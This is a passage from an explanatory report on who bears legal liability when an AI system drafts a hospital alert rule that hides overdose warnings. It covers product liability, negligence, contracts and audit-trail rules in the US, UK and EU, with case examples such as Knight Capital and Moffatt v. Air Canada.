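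The European Parliament is divided over reviving the idea. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets obligations for companies and does not itself give an injured person a right to damages. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discussed the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

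### How US law would treat Rule 27

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to tangible goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product.

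The closest US case is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey courts used a formula to estimate whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the formula after a released man allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the formula was not a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because the court regarded it as information and guidance rather than anything like a tangible good. The vendor of the maintenance layer could cite this ruling, but it sells its system, and Rule 27 did not guide anyone, because it removed a warning before the doctor could consider it.

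A federal court in Florida took a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas that the chatbots expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

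A New York appeals court was less receptive in July 2025, in lawsuits against social media companies over the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority held that a federal law protecting platforms from liability for other people's content barred the claims, even if the platforms were products. That protection would do little for the vendor, because its own system wrote Rule 27. Under Judge Conway's approach, the patient would base the claim on how the software behaved, not on the medical opinion behind the rule.

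The patient would then have to prove a design defect, and states use different tests. In some states, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is hard to apply to Rule 27 because ordinary patients have no particular expectations about when hospital software should stay silent. Other states weigh the product's risks against its benefits and usually require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

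The obvious alternative here is Rule 27 with a time limit. In the earlier example, the time limit would bring back 200 warnings a month, and the vendor could argue that extra warnings make doctors ignore the important ones. An expert could test this by running both versions on the same past cases and comparing the extra warnings with the overdoses caught. The EU test does not expressly require an alternative design, but a European patient would be wise to present one.

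US courts usually treat hospitals as providers of a service rather than sellers of products, so the patient would probably bring the product claim against the vendor and have to prove carelessness to recover from the hospital group. Under the EU's Directive, the same group risks strict liability as a manufacturer.

A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle whether AI systems are products by defining them as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer, much as under the EU's Article 8(2). The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session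 ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

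## Negligence by those who build, approve and use a rule

A US patient who sues a hospital usually has to prove that somebody was careless. A patient in England would often have to do the same because, according to the Law Gazette, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not apply to pure software. To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by falling below the required standard, and thereby caused damage of a kind that the law compensates.

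In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing law can deal with most harms from AI. Its statement does not bind the courts, and the UKJT concedes that negligence law "does not appear" to have been applied to AI failures so far.

Damage is the easiest element for the patient in the Rule 27 case to prove, because the injury was physical. Whether the patient can prove duty, breach and causation depends on who the defendant is.

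### Who owes the patient a duty

The prescribing doctor and the hospital group owe the patient a duty because they are treating the patient. The vendor has never dealt with the patient, but a lack of direct dealings has not protected manufacturers for over a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but New York's highest court still held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. A vendor that builds a maintenance layer on another company's model is in a similar position.

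Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that the maker of a narrow-purpose application is likely to be liable when it fails, while the developer of a general model is less likely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

The committee is not a legal person, so the patient would have to sue its members or their employer. The members may not owe a duty to a patient they never met. In many US states, a malpractice claim against a doctor requires a doctor-patient relationship, and approving an alert rule may not create one. The patient can usually avoid this problem by suing the hospital group, which has its own duty to run a reasonably safe system.

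### The cost of one more test

To prove a breach, the patient would point to something the defendant should have done. A well-known way to judge such a claim comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution would not have prevented every accident, *P* should count only those it would have prevented.

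Suppose the committee had considered replaying the 40 changes on past patients with failing kidneys. All the figures below are invented.

| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Finding the records and running the replay | $15,000 |
| Doctors' time on the warnings that a time limit would restore in a year (2,400 warnings, ten seconds each, $150 an hour) | $1,000 |
| ***B*** | **$16,000** |
| Warnings that Rule 27 hides from doctors of patients with failing kidneys in a year | 20 |
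| Extra chance of a serious injury for each hidden warning | 1% |
| Chance that the replay reveals the fault | 80% |
| ***P*** (20 × 0.01 × 0.8) | **0.16** |
| ***L*** | **$500,000** |
| ***P* × *L*** | **$80,000** |

On these figures, the replay was worth five times its cost in the first year alone, so skipping it was careless. It would still have been worthwhile even if the true risk were a quarter of the estimate.

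The calculation covers only the group of patients that turned out to matter. If the committee had listed 50 groups that could conceivably be at risk, replaying the changes on all of them would have cost $750,000. But the committee could have started with patients with kidney failure, who would have been near the top of the list.

Courts seldom have such neat figures, and juries do not usually multiply them. English judges weigh similar considerations without a formula. The formula also treats the group's money and the patient's health as interchangeable, which many people would reject. It is most useful when one side of the comparison is tiny. For example, the group could have emailed its doctors, at almost no cost, to say that a normal kidney test of any age would now hide the warning, and some would have replied that this was dangerous.

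The vendor could also have taken a precaution at little expense by having its software flag every drafted condition that relies on a past measurement without limiting how old that measurement can be. It would have had to build this check only once for all its customers.

### Industry custom and official standards

Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, because it suggests what is practical and what competent people think necessary, but it is not conclusive. So the committee could be negligent even if other hospitals also approve changes once a replay shows no problems. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had received the weather reports by radio. Few tug owners then supplied working receivers, but Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

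Courts defer more to custom when they judge doctors. Under the English *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, though a judge can reject an opinion that has no logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that *Bolam* still applies to clinicians who use AI. The committee could use the test to defend the medical idea behind Rule 27, that a normal kidney test makes an overdose less likely. It would be harder to use it to defend approving 40 changes in 20 minutes, which was a management decision.

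*Helling v. Carey* (1974), a rare American decision, went further. Eye doctors had not tested a woman for glaucoma because the profession did not routinely test people under 40, about one in 25,000 of whom has the disease. She lost much of her sight. The Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent as a matter of law because the test was cheap and harmless. Most courts have not followed the decision, but the patient's lawyers would certainly cite it.

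Compliance with an official standard is treated similarly. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after a hospital mishandled the fracture. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what care required, but not as conclusive proof. A standard is often a minimum, and it may not have been written with the hazard in question in mind. A certificate showing that the vendor tests its software for security would have little bearing on the hazard of old kidney tests. Conversely, if the hospital group's policy required a pharmacist to read every new rule and nobody did, the policy would be evidence against the group.

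Where using AI is customary, avoiding it can also create a legal risk. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the UKJT's warning that professionals "could be liable for failing to use AI" where a competent colleague would have used it. A hospital that left thousands of useless warnings in place might one day face that argument.

### When the employer pays

The usual reasons for making an employer pay for its employees' carelessness are that the employer profits from the work and can insure against its risks. Reviewing alerts is part of the committee members' jobs, so the hospital group would have to pay for their carelessness in approving Rule 27. The group would not normally pay if one of them gave bad advice about alerts to a friend's clinic at the weekend.

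The UKJT accepts that an employer can be vicariously liable for staff who misuse AI, but not for the AI system itself. Vicarious liability requires another person to be liable, and an AI system is not a legal person.

English hospitals also have a "non-delegable" duty to their patients, meaning that they remain responsible for work they hand over to others. The UKJT gives the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the trust cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. Mishcon de Reya adds that the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in allowing the use of AI.

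This could fill much of the gap left by the absence of vicarious liability for software. Traditionally, a hospital with such a duty must ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. But if software did the work, a court would have to decide what counts as a lack of care by software. The court might compare Rule 27 with what a careful pharmacist would have written, as Ayres and Balkin's general principle suggests.

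The employees remain personally liable for their own carelessness, although patients seldom sue them when an insured employer can pay. A court would expect a pharmacist on the committee to show a pharmacist's skill, even in a meeting. Her professional regulator could discipline her regardless of who paid the damages. Personal liability matters more for people who are not employees. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the hospital may not have to pay for their mistakes, and they carry their own insurance.

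### The doctor who never saw a warning

The patient must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the breach. This requires evidence of how often doctors change the dose when this kind of warning appears for a patient with failing kidneys. If they do so 60% of the time, the patient has proved causation on the balance of probabilities and can recover full damages. At 40%, the patient would generally recover no damages in England, while courts in some US states would award damages for the lost chance.

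Suppose Rule 27 hid the warning in 100 cases that ended in an overdose, and doctors would have heeded it in 40 of them. The rule would have caused 40 injuries, yet under the all-or-nothing approach none of the 100 patients could prove on these figures alone that theirs was one of the 40.

The hospital group might also argue that the doctor's decision to prescribe broke the chain of causation between Rule 27 and the injury. A later decision can break the chain if it is sufficiently independent and unexpected. But hospitals install dose warnings because doctors sometimes overlook a patient's kidney function, so it is hard to call that oversight unexpected. If the doctor was careless, the doctor and the group would usually both be liable.

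The doctor may not have been careless. A court would ask whether a competent doctor would have checked the date of the kidney test. If the patient had passed almost no urine for a day, relying on an old result would be hard to excuse. If nothing suggested a problem and the hospital had told its doctors that the software checked kidney function, relying on the software when it gave no warning would be more reasonable.

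The group's argument would be strongest if the doctor knew that the kidneys were failing and ordered the full dose anyway. But the doctor would then have learned nothing new from a warning, and the claim would probably fail because the lack of a warning made no difference.

The vendor can make a better argument of this type, because the committee was supposed to examine the text of Rule 27 and had the opportunity to do so. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which established a manufacturer's general duty to consumers in Britain, Lord Atkin limited the duty to goods that nobody was likely to examine before they reached the consumer. The patient would again reply that the vendor could foresee a hurried approval.

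### *Mobley v. Workday*

The US lawsuit closest to the vendor's position is a discrimination case, in which the claimants need not prove carelessness. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. One rejection came within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the software disproportionately excludes people because of race, age or disability.

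Workday replied that the laws Mobley relied on did not cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). The relevant statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let those based on disproportionate effects proceed.

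Lin imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know about the screening, so they would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor could be liable as their agent. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

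Her distinction is useful for decision rules. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". The software that applies Rule 27 works by rote, like the spreadsheet. The maintenance layer is closer to Workday's tools, because it worked out which warnings to hide. But the case helps the patient only by analogy, because a committee approved Rule 27's text before it took effect, and negligence law has no statutory definition that treats a vendor as a hospital.

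In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective for the age claim, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July she added applicants whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened to the collective. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026.

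More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer enables and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027 and has not ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

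### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling on a deployer's carelessness. The airline's chatbot had given Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. It found that the airline had breached this duty, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fare paid and the discounted price.

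The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada said Moffatt could have read it, but did not explain why customers should double-check one part of its website against another. The hospital group would face a similar objection if it blamed the doctor for not checking the underlying records when the screen showed no warning.

The decision gives little guidance on how much testing is enough. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal found a lack of care without discussing what tests the airline ran or should have run. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. A defendant with good test records might do better than Air Canada, even if its system made the same mistake.

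### What contracts can and cannot move

Businesses can agree in advance who will bear a loss. A warranty is a promise about a product, for example that the maintenance layer will report any group of patients missing from its tests. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for certain losses, and a cap limits how much a party has to pay. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says the UKJT expects companies in an AI supply chain to divide liability mainly by contract.

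Suppose the patient wins $500,000 from the hospital group. The vendor has agreed to indemnify the group for faults in its drafts, up to one year's fees, which are $120,000. The group recovers that amount and bears the other $380,000. Under a different contract, the group might have promised to indemnify the vendor for claims about any rule the committee approved. The group would then bear the whole loss, even if the patient had sued only the vendor.

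Companies in the middle of a supply chain need to check their contracts with both customers and suppliers. If the vendor promises to cover all of the hospitals' losses while the model developer's standard terms exclude all liability, the vendor will pay for faults in a model it did not train. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, written about the draft statement, advises companies to align their warranties, indemnities and liability caps along the chain, but a small vendor may have little power to negotiate with a large developer. In a dispute between businesses, such as Delta's with CrowdStrike, a cap can matter as much as proof of fault.

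None of these terms binds the patient, who did not agree to them. If the vendor goes bankrupt and cannot pay the indemnity, the group still owes the patient the full $500,000. The group also could not easily avoid this liability by having patients sign a waiver. UK law prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission.

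### Careful parties, unforeseen rules and financial losses

Negligence law compensates nobody if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the vendor's checks, the hospital's replay and the committee's reading each independently catch 90% of dangerous drafts. One dangerous draft in 1,000 will still get through all three. If they could not reasonably be expected to catch more, a patient injured by that draft has no claim in negligence, unless a non-delegable duty provides one.

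When several parties were careless, English law can relax the test of causation. Mishcon de Reya explains that a claimant may succeed by proving that each breach "materially contributed" to a single harm, even if none was necessary or sufficient by itself. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why this should not apply to AI. But the claimant must still prove a breach by each party that has to pay, so the relaxed test does not help when every party was careful. Finding the careless party may also be expensive, because many parties may be involved in one system. Giuffrida's list includes developers, trainers, data collectors, device makers, software owners and users.

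A negligence claim can succeed even if nobody foresaw the rule, as long as the kind of harm it caused was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, so it did not matter that nobody could have predicted the explosion. Similarly, an overdose is a foreseeable result of hiding dose warnings, even if nobody could have predicted the rule that hid them.

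The patient has a harder case if the harm came from several rules that were each harmless on their own. The danger may have been foreseeable in general, but no affordable test would have found the combination, so there may be no breach. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy would not change this.

Courts are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from economic loss, partly because one mistake can cost a great many people money. They make an exception where the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's interests or gave advice on which the claimant reasonably relied, as in Moffatt's case. The duty is usually much harder to establish for economic loss than for physical loss, although Bristows' *Can AI be sued* summarises the UKJT's draft as treating the two in essentially the same way.

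If a bank wrongly refuses someone a mortgage because of an AI-written rule, the applicant did not rely on the rule and may have no contract with the bank. The vendor that supplied the maintenance layer is even further removed from the applicant. Unless the refusal was discriminatory or broke some other law, the applicant may have no claim, even if the bank's committee approved the rule without reading it.

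## Audit trails required in regulated industries

To prove that the hospital group was careless, the patient needs evidence of what the committee knew and did before the injury. A group that kept no minutes may have little to hand over. Regulators in some industries require an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who or what changed something and on whose authority. The requirements differ on whose name goes on a change, what the organisation must keep and for how long, and which changes need fresh approval.

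### Signatures under the FDA's electronic-records rule

The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, applies when a drug or device company keeps FDA-required records electronically. The current text, in the eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), calls for a secure, computer-generated audit trail of the date and time operators create, change or delete a record. A later entry must not hide an earlier one.

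The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to, so the period depends on the rules for that record. For medical devices, those rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA aligned them with the international standard ISO 13485 (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The minimum period is much the same as before. Companies must keep records for the lifetime of the device, and for at least two years from its release. Since 2003, the FDA has generally chosen not to enforce the audit-trail clause by itself, although companies must still keep the underlying records.

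Under Part 11, a signed record must contain the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Each signature belongs to one individual, so a maintenance layer cannot have one. If Part 11 applied to Rule 27, a pharmacist on the committee could truthfully sign for approval but not for authorship. But Part 11 does not require an author's signature, so the record could be complete without mentioning the model that drafted the rule.

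Part 11 also makes it easy to sign many records quickly. Someone signing several records in one session must enter identifiers such as a user name and password for the first record, but only one of these for each later record. A committee member could sign 40 changes in a few minutes and comply fully.

### Approving future changes in advance

A medical device company normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software retrained every few months. Since the end of 2022, a US statute has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised plans through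 all three of its main routes to market.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, with the reason for each. A modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release them. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the tests will control the risks. The FDA kept this structure when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its own authorised plan can break the law.

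The company's protocol sets acceptance criteria for each planned change by specifying the performance measures, the statistical tests and the result that counts as a pass. The test data should represent the patients who will use the device, including by severity of disease, and the developers must not have used those data to build the new version. If a version fails, the company records the failure and does not release it. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. An investigator could therefore learn from these records how many attempts came before a pass.

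One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the hospital committee's problem. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants fewer false alarms. The plan lets the maker retrain the model, provided that the new version significantly reduces false alarms and detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did.

Comparing each version with the original prevents a gradual decline in performance. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. Three successive versions detect 94%, 93% and 92%. Each is one point worse than the version before it, but the third is three points worse than the original and exceeds the allowed loss. The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the previous version.

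A plan should also specify whether a person or the software will put each change into use, whether the change will be the same at every hospital, and how often changes will be made. The FDA is willing to consider plans for fully automatic changes and suggests limiting the range of those changes. The last human approval of such a change could be the approval of the plan, perhaps years earlier.

### What falls outside a plan

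A plan cannot change what the device is for, and in general it should not change the intended patients or conditions. In the alarm example, if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker cannot advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Similarly, if software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes learns to detect collapsed lungs, the maker needs a new application for that use even if the software detects them equally well, because the plan did not include it.

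A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the company tested it. In one hypothetical case, a company's plan allows it to improve its ventilator software for patients with a particular condition. But the company cannot follow the protocol and uses a different reference standard, which is the set of answers it treats as correct when scoring the software. It will probably need a new application even though the plan listed the improvement. Changing the plan itself generally requires FDA review as well. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan risks seizure of its products or a court order against it.

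These limits address two ways the hospital group could have weakened its replay. It could have dropped an inconvenient criterion after seeing the drafts, or quietly replaced the 3,000 cases. Under an authorised plan, the company would have to take either departure back to the regulator.

### Rule 27 under a change plan

Much hospital software that advises doctors is not a medical device under US law, because Congress excluded software whose reasoning a doctor can independently review. The exclusion may not cover a rule that hides a warning, since the doctor has nothing to review. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans covers only devices that contain an AI model, although the statute is broader. These plans authorise changes by the manufacturer, so they would not cover a hospital group that rewrote the software's rules on its own.

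If the supplier of the dose-warning software had made the 40 changes under an authorised plan, FDA reviewers would have read the acceptance criteria before any draft existed. Since the FDA wants test data to represent different degrees of illness, a reviewer might well have asked for a separate result for patients with failing kidneys. With enough of those patients in the test, Rule 27 would probably have failed, and the supplier would have had to leave it out.

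But if the FDA had accepted the committee's two criteria unchanged, Rule 27 would have passed and complied fully with the plan. The regulator would have authorised the test that missed the danger without seeing the rule. A plan moves the important review earlier and gives it to people who do not benefit from fewer warnings, but the criteria can still be incomplete.

An authorised plan may also affect who pays for an injury. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims about devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. No court appears to have decided whether the bar also covers claims about a version that the FDA never examined but whose test it approved in advance. If it does, a patient injured because the test was incomplete could lose a state-law claim.

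### EU rules for making medicines

European drug manufacturers follow Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which covers computer systems. The version in force, from 2011, calls for systems that record who enters, changes, confirms or deletes data, and for a documented reason whenever someone changes or deletes data relevant to manufacturing. Manufacturers keep the records of each batch for at least five years after certifying it, or one year after it expires if that is later.

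The requirement to record a reason is unusual and useful. If a log shows that a threshold went from 48 hours to unlimited, the recorded reason "to meet the 30% target" would be important evidence of someone's judgement, while the change alone would prove little. The requirement applies to changes in data, though, and a company could satisfy it with a few words such as "improved performance".

RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that the European Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. Under the draft Annex 22, manufacturers should not use generative AI, including language models, in critical applications. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted a risk-based approach instead of a ban. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop in the summer of 2026 and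 is reassessing the restriction, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

Annex 22 was not yet final in August 2026 (IntuitionLabs, 2026). According to Scilife, the agency's work plan was to send the final version to the Commission in the last quarter of the year. The main question for decision rules is whether a language model is "used in" a critical application if it only drafts a fixed rule that other software applies. A ban that covered only the software making each decision would still allow a language model in the maintenance layer to write that software's rules.

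### The Knight Capital failure

Financial regulators worry that a fault in automated trading can spread through a market in minutes. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits. A broker must describe its controls in writing, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. It must keep the reviews and certificates for three years, and the description for three years after the description is no longer in use.

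Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, broke this rule in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent out orders. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. A programming change in 2005 disabled that counter. Knight didn't test Power Peg after the change because it no longer used the function.

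In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Customers' orders then reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending new orders because it did not detect that earlier ones had been filled.

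Senior staff saw large holdings accumulate in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades involving 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million. The trades moved the market, so other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

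The SEC ordered Knight to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order did not name the technician or the chief executive.

### What Knight had certified

Knight had carried out reviews and produced certificates before the failure. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Knight had not documented the assessment well enough for later reviewers to find this gap. Until July 2012, the written description of its controls also omitted a trading desk that had made erroneous trades in the preceding months.

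In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied. The wording was an unintentional drafting error, and a report signed by eight senior employees contained a similar one. All nine people believed that Knight was complying, and their signatures are good evidence that they believed it, but not that they had sound reasons to.

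Requiring a company to name a senior person can still be worthwhile, because it gives that person a reason to ask questions before signing and stops the company from claiming that nobody was in charge. At Knight, asking "What could send orders that none of our controls would stop?" would have been more useful than asking "Do our controls work?"

### European trading rules

Under EU rules on algorithmic trading, a person designated by senior management must authorise a new trading algorithm or a substantial update to one. For every material change to the software, the firm's records must show when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. High-frequency traders must also keep records of their orders for five years. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

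Separating maker from approver works well for AI-written rules, but the audit requirements are written for a human maker. If a maintenance layer drafted a change, a firm might record the employee who started the program as the maker. The record would then name two people and omit the system that chose the wording.

When a firm reports a trade under EU law and an algorithm made the investment decision, the firm enters a code for that algorithm where it would otherwise identify a person. The code lets a regulator connect the trade with the program behind it, but does not make the software liable. A hospital could use similar codes to connect each rule with the version of the maintenance layer that drafted it.

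### US guidance for banks since April 2026

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 when they used mathematical models to lend money or measure risk. On 17 April 2026, federal regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

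The guidance recommends that objective experts challenge a model, with enough independence and standing to get it changed. It also recommends that a bank generally assess and document the assumptions and judgements behind a model before first using it. Both would help after a harmful decision. A bank that had documented a lending rule this way would have a record of why it thought the rule was sound.

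But two exclusions in the guidance can leave an AI-written decision rule uncovered. The guidance excludes generative AI because the regulators consider it new and quickly changing. It also excludes fixed, rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Suppose a bank's language model drafts the rule "refuse the loan if the applicant has changed address three times in two years". The guidance does not cover the model, because it is generative, and may exclude the rule as a fixed process of this kind. If the system had derived the rule from a statistical analysis of past loans, as Mahesh and colleagues' system did with founders, the bank would find it harder to argue that the rule had no theory behind it.

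The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the federal regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that the guidance left bankers to decide for themselves how to handle AI agents. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators have since published a guide with questions, documents and risk levels for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

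In autumn 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and AI agents, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order in October. The framework recommends basing controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This test suits decision rules better than the April guidance does, because it applies whether or not a rule counts as a model. However, examiners "may" use the framework but are not required to, and banks do not have to adopt it.

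The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and says that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it, but does not name the person. An FDA-regulated company could not sign a record without naming the signer.

### Logs under the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify dangerous situations, detect substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Other laws may require a longer period.

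The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally does not require the logs to identify those people, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify whoever verified the result.

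The provider's technical documentation is often better evidence than the logs. It must include the main design choices, the reasons for them, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider keeps it for ten years after the system goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a system that keeps learning can change without one if the provider planned and documented the changes in the first assessment. This is similar to the FDA's change plans but has less detail on how to test each change.

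It is unclear how much of this would apply to Rule 27. The maintenance layer is an AI system, but a vendor could argue that it only drafts text for a committee and is not itself high-risk. The dose-warning software is more plainly part of medical care, but its supplier could argue that software applying fixed rules is not AI. If both arguments succeeded, neither company would have to keep logs under the Act. The patient could reply that the Act's exclusion covers only rules defined solely by people.

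### Tracing aircraft software to its requirements

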